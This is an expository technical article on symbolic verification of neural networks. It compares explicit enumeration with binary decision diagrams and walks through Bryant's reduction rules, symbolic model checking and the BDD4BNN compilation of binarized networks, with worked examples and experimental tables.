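# Symbolic verification of neural networks with decision diagrams, SAT and SMT

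## Checking a neural network by listing its states

Neural network verification is the task of proving or refuting a precise statement about a trained network for every input the statement covers. Testing runs the network on only a sample of inputs, so it can miss one that violates the statement. The most direct way to verify is to check every input one by one. Symbolic verification instead uses a formula or diagram that represents many inputs at once. A common argument for it is that it scales better than listing because it needs less memory. Whether that is true depends on how much memory listing needs, which is easiest to see on a network small enough to list by hand.

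### Two kinds of neuron

A neural network is a function built from small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed. In a feed-forward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and values travel in one direction, from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output.

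According to Urban and Miné's *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, x). For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 outputs 4 on inputs 3 and 1, because the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. On inputs 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the neuron outputs 0.

A binarized neuron is much cruder. Its weights are all +1 or −1, and its inputs and output each take one of two values. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, write the two values as +1 and −1; Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, write them as true and false, or 1 and 0, and the choice makes no difference to what the network can compute. In the second notation the neuron is true exactly when

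w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b ≥ 0,

which amounts to a weighted vote compared with a threshold. A weight of −1 on x has the same effect as a weight of +1 on "not x", apart from a constant, because −x = (1 − x) − 1. So x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0 turns into "at least 2 of (x1, not x2, x3) are true". Every binarized neuron reduces in this way to a cardinality constraint, a condition that at least k of n Boolean values are true. This is what makes binarized networks so convenient for logic tools: there is no arithmetic left except counting.

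### What a verifier has to decide

A property is a precise statement about a network's inputs and outputs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), a property requires the output to lie in one set whenever the input lies in another. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks turn distances, angles and speeds into steering advice. Jia and Rinard (2021) use one of its properties as their test in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. The property sets ranges for the position and speed of a nearby intruder and requires the advice "strong left" throughout those ranges, even if the previous advice was "weak right".

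Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given input. For an image classifier with real-valued pixels, the distance limits how much the pixel values may change. For a binarized network, Yang and colleagues count the flipped bits, known as the Hamming distance.

An input that violates the property is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm one by running the network once, but there is no such quick check for the claim that no counterexample exists. When two tools disagree, the field's annual competition therefore puts the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the organisers accept that tool's answer if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample.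 A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

That scoring measures two properties that recur throughout the literature, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time and memory. Soundness is essential for safety. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds on the network's output that are wider than necessary, and when the bounds are too wide to prove a true property, the result is what *FAME* (2026) describes as a "don't know" state. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead count a verifier as complete if it answers "true" for every true property. They point out that a heuristic search for counterexamples is complete in this sense if it answers "true" whenever it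 finds none, even though that answer proves nothing.

### Visiting states one at a time

Explicit-state checking comes from model checking, which Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012), in *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, describe as an automatic technique for verifying hardware and software with finitely many states, or with a finite-state abstraction. A state is a snapshot of the system, with a value for every variable. Pelánek, in *Fighting State Space Explosion*, gives the basic procedure. The program keeps a list called Wait, with the states it still has to examine, and a list called Visited, with the states it has already found. It begins with the system's initial state in Wait and then repeats four steps:

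1. Take a state from Wait.
2. Test it against the property. If it fails, stop and report it as a counterexample.
3. Generate its successors, meaning every state the system can enter next.
4. Record each successor that is not yet in Visited, and put it in Wait as well.

When Wait is empty, the program has examined every state the system can reach, and the property holds. Visited keeps the program from examining the same states over and over in a system with loops. It also takes up most of the memory, since a state can be 100 bytes long and the list may hold many millions of them.

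A feed-forward network is simpler to check because it has no loops. Each input leads to one set of hidden values and then to one output. The program can generate the inputs in counting order (000, 001, 010 and so on), run the network on each, and test the result. The counter shows which inputs the program has covered, so the program doesn't need a Visited list, which is important for the argument about memory.

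### A network with three inputs

Consider a binarized network with inputs x1, x2 and x3, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 is true if at least 2 of (x1, x2, x3) are true.
- h2 is true if at least 2 of (x1, not x2, x3) are true.
- y is true if both h1 and h2 are true.

The output is a binarized neuron too, with the condition "at least 2 of (h1, h2)". The constraint for h2 also happens to be the sample that Yang and colleagues use to show the input format of their solver. There are eight possible inputs:

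| x1 | x2 | x3 | True among (x1, x2, x3) | h1 | True among (x1, not x2, x3) | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, y equals "x1 and x3". The input x2 affects both hidden neurons but never the output. If x1 and x3 are both true, each hidden neuron has the two votes it needs. If only one of them is true, h1 gets a second vote only when x2 is true, and h2 only when x2 is false, so one of the two neurons falls short. If neither is true, each hidden neuron gets at most one vote. This is not obvious from the neurons' definitions, and nobody would spot it by eye in a network of realistic size.

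Two queries can now serve as a test for any verification method.

*Can flipping x2 change y?* No, because y is the same in any two rows that differ only in x2. It is 0 in the pairs 000 and 010, 001 and 011, and 100 and 110, and it is 1 in the pair 101 and 111.

*Can y be true while x1 is false?* The answer is again no, because y is 0 in all four rows where x1 = 0.

Both answers are proofs because the table covers every input. Enumeration finds violations just as easily. Suppose the property is local robustness around the input 111 at a distance of one flipped bit. Flipping x2 gives 101 and leaves y at 1, but flipping x1 gives 011 and changes y to 0, so 011 is a counterexample. The same property holds around 000, since 100, 010 and 001 all give 0. It fails there at distance two, because 101 is two flips away and gives 1.

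### State explosion

Each Boolean variable doubles the number of rows, because every existing row appears once with the new variable false and once with it true. Three variables therefore gave eight rows, and n variables give 2^n, an exponential growth called the state explosion problem.

*The fast and the capacious* reports that the program GPUexplore 3.0 explores up to 144 million states per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, listing every state of 30 Boolean variables takes about seven seconds, 40 variables take two hours, 50 take three months, and 60 take about 250 years. Checking a neural network this way would usually take longer, since running a network on an input is usually more work than generating a state of a simple model. The largest networks in *BDD4BNN* have 784 binary inputs, enough for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 2^784, or about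 10^236, possible combinations of input values.

Checking local robustness requires listing only the inputs near a given image, but this list grows quickly with the number of pixels allowed to flip. About 2.5 trillion inputs lie within five flipped pixels of such an image, and a program running at the same speed would check them in under five hours. Checking every input within seven flipped pixels would take nearly eight years.

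The explosion is even worse when a network carries information from one moment to the next. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) counts the reachable states of chains of spiking neurons, which build up a charge over time, fire, and then need a recovery period. In its most detailed model, one neuron has 18 reachable states, a chain of two has 246, a chain of three 13,180, and a chain of four 362,289. For these networks, the program does need its Visited list, because the network can return to an earlier state.

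### Inputs that nobody can list

A real-valued input has infinitely many possible values even within a narrow range, so they cannot all be listed. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, describing the state space as discrete for networks that compute with a few bits and continuous for real-valued networks. A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so a 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion bit patterns. Checking them at 144 million a second would take half a minute, but checking every combination of two such inputs would take about 4,000 years.

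One option is to check only the points of a grid, but a grid that is too coarse can miss violations between its points, as the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains. Jia and Rinard avoid this by putting a rounding layer in front of the network. In operation, the layer moves every sensor reading to the nearest grid point, so the rest of the network never receives values between grid points. For their version of ACAS Xu, the grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds, 860,672 points in all. Running every point through a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons took 0.384 seconds, and through one with seven layers of 100 neurons 0.866 seconds. The check is sound and complete for the rounded network, and it also covers rounding errors if it runs the same implementation that the aircraft will use.

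This is a strong result for a method that looks naive, and it shows that explicit checking is sometimes the right choice. The result depends on the network having only five inputs and the application tolerating coarse rounding. Jia and Rinard recommend the method only under those conditions, and an image with hundreds of pixels fits neither condition well.

### The symbolic alternative

Symbolic verification works from the definitions of the neurons, without writing out the table. Solver-based methods, as Urban and Miné describe them, usually turn the network into a set of constraints and add the negation of the property. Any solution to the combined constraints is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. For the second query above, the constraints are the three neuron definitions together with "y is true" and "x1 is false". If y is true, so are h1 and h2. But when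 x1 is false, h1 is true only if x2 and x3 are both true, and h2 is true only if x2 is false. These conditions contradict each other, so y must be false in all four rows with x1 = 0, and there is no need to check each row. Other symbolic methods build a decision diagram of the whole function and read the answers off it. The constraint-based approach also extends to real-valued inputs, because a single constraint such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 covers infinitely many values. Symbolic verification can still be slow. The problem is NP-complete for common types of network, and every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case.

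### Memory and time are separate questions

A method that "scales better" can need less memory or less time, but not always both. For model checking in general, Pelánek names memory as the main bottleneck, and many of the remedies he reviews save memory but take more time. State caching, for example, deletes some of the stored states when memory fills up, so the search has to examine some states again. In his experiments, a well-chosen caching strategy usually cut memory use to between 10 and 30 percent of what the full list required, but did not change the number of distinct states.

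Listing the inputs of a feed-forward network takes little memory. A program that does this for a binarized network with 784 inputs needs a 784-bit counter plus room for the network and one run of it, but it will never finish. The argument that symbolic methods save memory therefore applies only to systems that need a Visited list, such as networks with feedback, or to tasks that require keeping the full set of inputs with some property. Symbolic methods can also use a lot of memory, since a formula or diagram can grow very large. In the spiking-neuron experiments, a decision-diagram package hit its 2 GB limit on a network of five neurons. Any comparison therefore has to measure memory and time separately, and to specify whether the explicit method stores the states it visits.

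## How a binary decision diagram stores a large set in little memory

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function as a series of yes/no tests on its variables. It can also represent a set of states, namely those for which the function is true. A program can therefore store its Visited list as a diagram. The memory the list needs depends on the size of the diagram, which may be small even when the set is very large. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) gave these diagrams their modern form by taking an older kind of decision graph and requiring every path to test the variables in the same order.

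### From eight rows to two tests

The three-input network, whose output y equals "x1 and x3", shows how the compression works. With the order x1, x2, x3, its table becomes a decision tree with one node that tests x1, two that test x2, four that test x3, and eight leaves that hold the values of y. To evaluate an input, start at the top and follow the 0-branch or the 1-branch at each node. So far this saves nothing. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, shrinks such a tree with three rules that leave the function unchanged:

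1. Merge equal leaves. The eight leaves become a single 0 and a single 1.
2. Merge equal nodes, meaning nodes that test the same variable and whose branches lead to the same places. Under x1 = 0, both x3 nodes lead to 0 on either branch, so they become one node. Under x1 = 1, both x3 nodes lead to 0 if x3 is 0 and to 1 if x3 is 1, so they also become one.
3. Drop redundant tests, meaning nodes whose two branches lead to the same place. The x3 node under x1 = 0 goes, and the arrows into it now point straight to the leaf 0. That makes the x2 node above it redundant too. Under x1 = 1, both branches of the x2 node lead to the same x3 node, so this x2 node also goes.

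Two decision nodes remain, and a program can store them like this:

| Node | If the variable is 0, go to | If it is 1, go to |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | leaf 0 | the x3 node |
| x3 | leaf 0 | leaf 1 |

Both earlier queries now have immediate answers. Flipping x2 cannot change y, because no node tests x2. And y cannot be true while x1 is false, because the 0-branch of x1 leads directly to the leaf 0.

For a given variable order, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Bryant proves this by induction on the number of variables that affect the function. If no variable does, the function is constant and its diagram is a single leaf. Otherwise, setting the earliest variable that affects it to 0 and then to 1 gives two functions that depend on fewer variables, and by the induction hypothesis each has only one reduced diagram. The top node must test this variable, since a test of any earlier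 one would be redundant, and its branches must lead to those two diagrams, so the whole diagram is determined.

Because a function's diagram is unique, some hard questions about the function become easy once the diagram is built, and the difficulty lies in building it. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their diagrams match, and a property holds exactly when the diagram of its violations is the leaf 0. According to Hu's *Formal Hardware Verification with BDDs*, typical software merges all its diagrams into one shared graph, so it can compare two functions by comparing two pointers.

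### Computing with diagrams

Programs build a binary decision diagram by starting with the diagrams of single variables, which have one node each, and combining them. Starting from the truth table would lose the memory savings, because the table has 2^n rows for n variables.

To compute "h1 and h2" for the two hidden neurons, the program moves down both diagrams together. If x1 = 0, h1 reduces to "x2 and x3", and h2 reduces to "not x2, and x3". One of these is false for either value of x2, so the result is 0. If x1 = 1, they reduce to "x2 or x3" and "not x2, or x3". For either value of x2, one of these is true and the other equals x3, so the result is x3. The x2 tests are redundant, and the program reaches the same two-node diagram without writing down any rows. An "or" works the same way with a different rule at the leaves, and "not" swaps the leaves 0 and 1.

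A naive version of this double descent could make exponentially many recursive calls. Bryant's program avoids this by recording the result for each pair of nodes in a table, so it combines each pair only once. Its running time is therefore at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. In his experiments, 40 to 50 percent of table lookups found a stored result.

The operation "exists" removes a variable. The formula "there exists an x3 such that y" is true whenever at least one value of x3 makes y true. A program computes it by setting x3 to 0 and then to 1 in y, and taking the "or" of the two results. It sets a variable to a constant simply by redirecting every arrow into a node that tests the variable to that node's 0-branch or 1-branch. In the example, x3 = 0 gives the constant 0 and x3 = 1 gives x1, so the result is x1.

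Counting solutions takes one pass from the leaves to the top. Let i(v) be the position of node v's variable in the order, with the leaves at position n + 1. The leaf 0 has count 0, the leaf 1 has count 1, and every other node has the count

c(v) = c(low)·2^(i(low) − i(v) − 1) + c(high)·2^(i(high) − i(v) − 1),

where low and high are the nodes at the ends of its 0-branch and 1-branch. The powers of two account for the variables that a branch skips. In the example, the x3 node has count 1. The x1 node has count 1·2^(3 − 1 − 1) = 2, because x2 is free, and the two solutions are 101 and 111. (If the top node tests a later variable than x1, the total doubles once for each variable before it.) The formula in the 1986 paper lacked the "− 1", a mistake that Adnan Darwiche pointed out in 2001. Without it, this diagram would appear to have eight solutions, the whole table.

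The same pass can count counterexamples. The inputs within one flip of 111 are those with at least two true bits, which are exactly the inputs that make h1 true. The diagram for "h1 and not y" therefore represents the counterexamples to local robustness around 111 at distance one, and its count is 2, for 011 and 110. Counting takes time proportional to the number of nodes, however many solutions there are, and finding one solution takes at most n steps. Listing all of them can be infeasible, since a small diagram may have 2^700 solutions.

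### Reaching every state at once

These operations are enough to replace the explicit search with its Wait and Visited lists. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic model checking*, presented a general method for doing so, and Hu describes the basic loop. It needs a diagram R for the set of states reached so far, which at first contains only the initial state. It also needs a diagram T for the transition relation, the set of all pairs of a state and a possible successor. T has two copies of each state variable, one for the present value and one, marked with a prime, for the next. The program then repeats three steps:

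1. Compute "R and T", which restricts the pairs to those that start in R.
2. Apply "exists" to the present variables and any external inputs. What remains is the set of all successors of all states in R. Rename the primed variables to unprimed ones.
3. Take the "or" of this set and R. If the result equals R, stop; otherwise it becomes the new R.

A shift register with three bits makes a good example. At each step a new bit of either value enters at x1, the old x1 moves to x2, and the old x2 moves to x3. The transition relation is "x2′ equals x1, and x3′ equals x2", with no condition on x1′. Starting from 000, the loop runs as follows:

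| Round | Formula for R | States in R | Decision nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not x1, not x2, not x3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | not x2, not x3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | not x3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | true | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | true (no change, so stop) | 8 | 0 |

The set of reached states, R, doubles in each round while its diagram shrinks. A 100-bit register reaches all 2^100 states after 100 rounds, and the diagram for R never has more than 100 decision nodes. An explicit search would have to store about 10^30 states. The diagram for the transition relation, T, has 297 decision nodes, three for each of the 99 copied bits, as long as the variable order places each primed variable next to the one it copies. To check a property, the program computes the "and" of R and the set of forbidden states. The property holds if the result is the leaf 0, which means that no forbidden state is reachable.

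The number of rounds can be a problem, since a system may need millions of steps to reach its most distant state. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) describe how to compute two-step transitions from T, then four-step transitions from those, and so on. This reduces the number of rounds to roughly its logarithm, but they warn that the diagrams for the longer transitions are often too large to be practical.

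### Circuits with 10^29 states

Burch and colleagues wrote in 1992 that published explicit methods could handle at most 10^8 reachable states. They tested their own method on simple processor pipelines, which read two numbers from a set of four registers, combine them, and write the result back. The registers had 1 to 12 bits, and the pipelines could perform exclusive-or, addition, or both. For the exclusive-or pipeline, they checked that the destination register received the correct result whenever the pipeline had not stalled.

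The 12-bit pipeline has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. Listing them would take about 33 trillion years at 144 million states per second, the speed of a modern graphics processor. For an 8-bit exclusive-or pipeline, the decision diagram of the transition relation had 42,000 nodes, and verification took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation.

As the registers became wider, the number of states grew exponentially, but the number of nodes in the transition relation grew only linearly and the running time polynomially. Burch and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the circuit. They grouped the variables by bit position, and only a fixed number of signals (the control bits and the carry of the addition) pass from one position to the next. Adding the exclusive-or operation to the addition pipeline roughly doubled the number of nodes.

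Burch and colleagues did not run an explicit tool on the same pipelines, but this hardly weakens the result because the gap is 21 orders of magnitude. It is less clear how far the result generalises. They state that BDDs are a heuristic that does not change the worst-case complexity of model checking, and that a multiply operation in the pipeline would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable.

Later experience with hardware was mostly favourable. In his doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Model Checking*, McMillan (1992) used the method on the protocol that keeps a commercial multiprocessor's memory caches consistent, and found subtle errors that random simulation would have been very unlikely to trigger. Hu's rule of thumb is that the basic loop can usually handle circuits with up to about a hundred one-bit memory elements and refined versions routinely handle a few hundred, though he finds performance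 on any particular circuit extremely hard to predict. Chaki and Gurfinkel (2018), in *BDD-Based Symbolic Model Checking*, judge that the technique increased the size of the state spaces model checkers could explore by several orders of magnitude.

### The diagram of a single neuron

For a binarized neuron with the condition "at least k of n literals are true", where a literal is a variable or its negation, Zhang and colleagues build the diagram as a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. Evaluation starts in the top left corner and moves one row down for each true literal and one column to the right for each false one. The position in the grid encodes how many literals have been true and how many false, and nothing else about the literals already read affects the result. After k true literals, the path leaves the grid at the bottom and ends at the leaf 1. After n − k + 1 false ones, at most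 k − 1 literals can be true, so the path leaves on the right and ends at the leaf 0.

The diagram therefore has k(n − k + 1) decision nodes. For h1, "at least 2 of 3", this gives 2 × 2 = 4 nodes. A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 has 392 × 393 = 154,056 nodes, and no other threshold gives a larger diagram. At 20 bytes per node, the diagram takes up about 3 megabytes, while the truth table for the same neuron has 2^784 rows. The variable order does not affect the diagram's size, because the neuron's output depends only on how many literals are true.

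This compactness depends on all the weights having the same magnitude. With arbitrary weights, the diagram must distinguish running sums instead of counts, and there may be exponentially many sums. *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) proves that some neurons have large diagrams under every variable order. In its construction for n inputs, some level of the diagram has at least 2^(√n/2) nodes. For 784 inputs, that is at least 16,384 nodes on one level, compared with at most 392 for a binarized neuron.

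However, the construction uses weights as large as 2^55, and Hosaka and colleagues note that the diagram's size stays polynomial in the number of inputs if the weights do. With 784 Boolean inputs and 8-bit weights, the running sum can take only about 100,000 values, so no level can have many more than 100,000 nodes. Such a diagram is far larger than a binarized neuron's but still small enough to store.

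### Where the compression fails

The variable order can decide whether a diagram fits in memory at all. Bryant's standard example is the function

(a1 and b1) or (a2 and b2) or … or (an and bn).

Bryant counts 2n decision nodes with the order a1, b1, a2, b2 and so on, and 2(2^n − 1) with all the a's before all the b's. For n = 20, that is 40 nodes against 2,097,150. In the paired order, once both variables in a pair have values, it only matters whether any pair so far was true. In the other order, each of the 2^20 combinations of a's leaves a different function of the b's, and each function needs its own node.

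Finding the best variable order is a coNP-complete problem, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. But Bryant found in 1986 that someone who understands a circuit can usually choose a good order. He verified a family of arithmetic logic units, the part of a processor that adds and compares numbers. When he interleaved the bits of the two operands, the largest diagram grew roughly in proportion to the word size, from 197 nodes for 4-bit numbers to 2,897 for 64-bit numbers. When he put all the bits of one operand before those of the other, the growth was exponential. A good order is harder to choose for a trained network than for an adder, because each neuron in a fully connected layer receives every input, and no natural pairing stands out.

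Some functions need a large diagram under every variable order. Bryant proved in 1986 that under every order, at least one output bit of an n-bit multiplier needs 2^(n/8) or more nodes. His proof splits the order of the 2n input bits in the middle. One factor has at least half of its bits before the split, and the other has at least half of its bits after it. This gives at least n²/4 pairs of an early bit from the first factor and a late bit from the second. Each pair contributes to one of fewer than 2n output bits, so some output bit has at least n/8 such pairs. Multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits of the other number, so when the second factor is a power of two, the position of its single 1 determines which early bit appears at that output. The diagram must therefore distinguish all 2^(n/8) combinations of those early bits, because any of the bits might still be selected.

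This left open whether each output bit might have a good order of its own. *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions* (Bryant, 1991) showed that the middle bits do not, because they need at least on the order of 2^(n/8), or about 1.09^n, nodes under any order. For 64-bit numbers, 2^(n/8) is only 256, and a diagram of that size would be easy to store. *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (Woelfel, 2000) raised the bound for a middle bit to 2^(n/2)/96, or about 45 million nodes at 64 bits.

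Real diagrams are larger still. According to the lecture slides *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (also the title of Bryant's survey), the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier need 40,563,945 nodes in total, and each extra bit multiplies that number by 2.86. At that rate, a 32-bit multiplier would need about 800 trillion nodes. The theorem concerns products of two variable numbers, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary trained neuron, which multiplies its inputs by constants. It is relevant when a network multiplies two values that both depend on the input, as attention layers in language models do.

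For binarized networks, the main danger is that diagrams can grow too large when neurons are combined. Combining can also shrink them, as with h1 and h2, whose diagrams have four nodes each but only two when combined. But the "and" or "or" of two diagrams can have about as many nodes as the product of their sizes, and Bryant gives examples that reach half that product. In his a-and-b function, each term "ai and bi" has a diagram of two nodes under any variable order, but joining twenty of them with "or" under the bad order produces the diagram with more than two million nodes.

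Neurons in the same layer behave similarly because they receive the same inputs with different signs. After 392 of 784 inputs, the diagram of one neuron has to distinguish at most 393 counts. A joint diagram for ten neurons has to distinguish combinations of ten counts, and there can be up to 393^10, or about 10^26, of them. A good input order, or neurons with similar weights, may keep the number much lower, but small diagrams for the individual neurons do not guarantee this. Restricting a query to a small region of inputs also limits which combinations can occur, and Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they build diagrams for whole networks.

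## Compiling binarized networks into decision diagrams

Compiling a network means converting it into a diagram once and then answering queries from the diagram. Zhang and colleagues built BDD4BNN to do this for binarized networks. It treats the network as a chain of blocks, expresses each block as a set of cardinality constraints, and builds the diagrams one block at a time. While building them, it discards every combination of values that the chosen inputs cannot produce, which keeps many of the diagrams small enough to store.

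### From layers to counting

A block consists of three layers. A linear layer computes the weighted sums, a batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales each sum with constants from training, and a binarisation layer keeps only the sign. Real numbers occur inside the block, but only the values +1 and −1 enter and leave it. A neuron outputs +1 exactly when

α·(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0,

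where b is the bias and μ, σ, α and γ are the normalisation constants, with σ positive. If α is positive, rewriting the ±1 values as true and false turns this into "at least k of n literals are true", where

k = (n + μ − b − γσ/α)/2, rounded up.

The literal for an input with weight −1 is its negation. A negative α reverses the inequality, so every literal is negated and the threshold changes to match. If α is 0, the output is constant. Rounding the threshold removes real numbers from the problem without changing the result, because the number of true literals is always an integer.

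*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the same work, includes the example of a neuron with the condition −x1 + x2 + x3 + 2.7 ≥ 0. The formula gives k = (3 − 2.7)/2 = 0.15, which rounds up to 1, so the neuron computes "at least 1 of (not x1, x2, x3)".

The last block instead computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Comparing two classes means subtracting one set of weights from the other. Each difference is +2, 0 or −2, so the inputs with equal weights drop out and the rest form another cardinality constraint. A class wins if it beats every other class, with ties going to the class listed first. Ten classes therefore need 10 × 9 = 90 constraints.

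### Joining the blocks inside a region

The set of inputs within r flips of a given image is also a cardinality constraint, because at least n − r pixels must agree with the image. Its diagram is the grid from the previous section, with (n − r)(r + 1) decision nodes. For 784 pixels and four flips, 3,900 nodes represent 15.7 billion images. The tool also accepts regions in which some pixels vary freely and the others stay fixed.

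For each block, the tool then takes three steps:

1. Build the diagram of each neuron's constraint and link it to a new variable for the neuron's output, as in "h1 equals (at least 2 of x1, x2, x3)". Take the "and" of all these diagrams and the set of possible inputs. The result contains every possible input of the block paired with its output.
2. Apply "exists" to the block's input variables. This leaves the set of outputs that can occur, which are the only inputs the next block has to handle.
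3. Join the block to the diagram of all earlier blocks with "and", and remove the variables between them with "exists".

After the last block there is one diagram per class, and together they divide up the region.

In the three-input network, the region within one flip of 111 contains four inputs. Of these, 111 and 101 make both hidden neurons true, while 011 and 110 make only h1 true. The output neuron therefore must be evaluated for only two of the four combinations of hidden values. It is true when both hidden neurons are true and false when only h1 is. Removing h1 and h2 leaves 111 and 101 in the diagram for "true", and 011 and 110 in the diagram for "false".

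Step 2 matters far more in a large network. A layer of 100 neurons has 2^100 possible outputs, but a region of four million inputs can produce at most four million of them. In the extension, Zhang and colleagues switched this step off for a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, and every run at distances 2 to 4 reached either the 8-hour time limit or the 256 GB memory limit. With the step switched on, the same runs took 40 seconds or less on a single worker.

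The order of the "and" operations also affects how long compilation takes. For one network, building the two halves of a layer separately and then combining them took 1,599 seconds, compared with 6,319 seconds when adding one neuron at a time. The block structure seems to be essential. When Zhang and colleagues tried to build diagrams for the same networks from a general Boolean formula of the kind SAT solvers take as input, all 12 attempts ran out of time. Building them directly from the blocks took between 0.3 seconds and half an hour.

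### What a finished diagram can answer

A yes/no robustness query stops at the first counterexample. A diagram also gives the exact number of counterexamples and shows which classes they fall into. Zhang and colleagues tested a network, P11, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons. There are 15,701,874,581 images within four pixel flips of a certain image of a 1. They found that the network classifies 12,939,606,785 of them as a 1 and the other 2,762,267,796 as a 2. This proves that the network is not robust there, but also that it never mistakes these images for any digit other than 2. Approximate counters, which work from a SAT encoding, can only estimate such numbers.

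With these counts, a user can ask for a tolerable error rate instead of perfect robustness. For an image of a 2, one of the smaller networks had no counterexamples within one flip, and at most 3 percent of the inputs within four flips were counterexamples. The tool finds such distances by reusing its diagrams. It shrinks the region with a single "and" per class, and extends it by compiling only the inputs at exactly the next distance and adding them with "or". Extending can still be slow, and the search for this image took almost four hours.

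Diagrams can also explain decisions in two ways. A *prime implicant explanation* is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the answer, whatever the other inputs in the region are. *Essential features* are the input values shared by all inputs with a given answer. For the three-input network, "x1 and x3 are true" is the explanation for the answer "true", and both values are essential features. For the answer "false", "x1 is false" is one explanation and "x3 is false" is another, but there are no essential features because neither value occurs in every such input. In the extension, Zhang and colleagues let the 28 pixels in the top row of an image of a 0 vary freely and found that none of them affected the answer.

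Once the diagram is built, these queries take little time. For a network with 100 inputs and 150 hidden neurons, building the diagrams and counting the counterexamples at distance 4 took 1,285 seconds on average, of which the counting took less than five.

### Which networks fit

Zhang and colleagues trained 12 networks, P1 to P12, to recognise handwritten digits from black-and-white images of various sizes. Each run had one processor core, a machine with 128 GB of memory, and a limit of eight hours. They first compiled the five smallest networks for all possible inputs:

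| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Time (seconds) | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 20 | about 0 | 288 |
| P2 | 16 | 32 | 0.78 | 18,864 |
| P3 | 16 | 64, 32 | 28 | 17,636 |
| P4 | 36 | 15, 10 | 10,925 | 152,830,875 |
| P5 | 64 | 10 | over 8 hours | – |

The four networks that were successfully compiled are barely usable as classifiers. Their accuracy is between 12 and 29 percent, while guessing among ten digits would give 10 percent. The compression is also modest for the smallest networks. P1's diagram has 288 nodes for only 512 possible inputs. P4 compresses better, with 153 million nodes for 69 billion inputs.

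For P5 to P12, the researchers compiled only the inputs within a given number of flips of an image, and tried ten images per network. The node counts below are averages over the runs that finished:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Nodes, distance 4 | Nodes, distance 5 | Nodes, distance 6 | Failures, distance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 64 | 10 | 36,796 | 176,107 | 592,104 | none |
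| P6 | 100 | 50 | 1,018,571 | 11,375,842 | 41,883,970 | 5 time |
| P7 | 100 | 100 | 1,575,722 | 16,163,078 | – | 10 memory |
| P8 | 100 | 50, 20 | 1,668,027 | 20,519,582 | 172,369,297 | 1 time |
| P9 | 100 | 100, 50 | 2,005,666 | 29,323,244 | – | 10 memory |
| P10 | 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 1,603,920 | 19,844,299 | 173,316,483 | 5 time |
| P11 | 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 86,413 | 556,774 | 2,881,468 | none |
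| P12 | 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 493,820 | 5,739,602 | 16,241,733 | 1 time |

Every run up to distance 4 succeeded. Of the 80 runs at distance 5, 75 succeeded, four timed out and one ran out of memory. Only 48 of the 80 runs at distance 6 succeeded, and 20 of the 32 failures were due to memory. All 20 occurred on P7 and P9, the two networks with a layer of 100 neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor in how much time and memory a run needs, and that the number of layers has no consistent effect.

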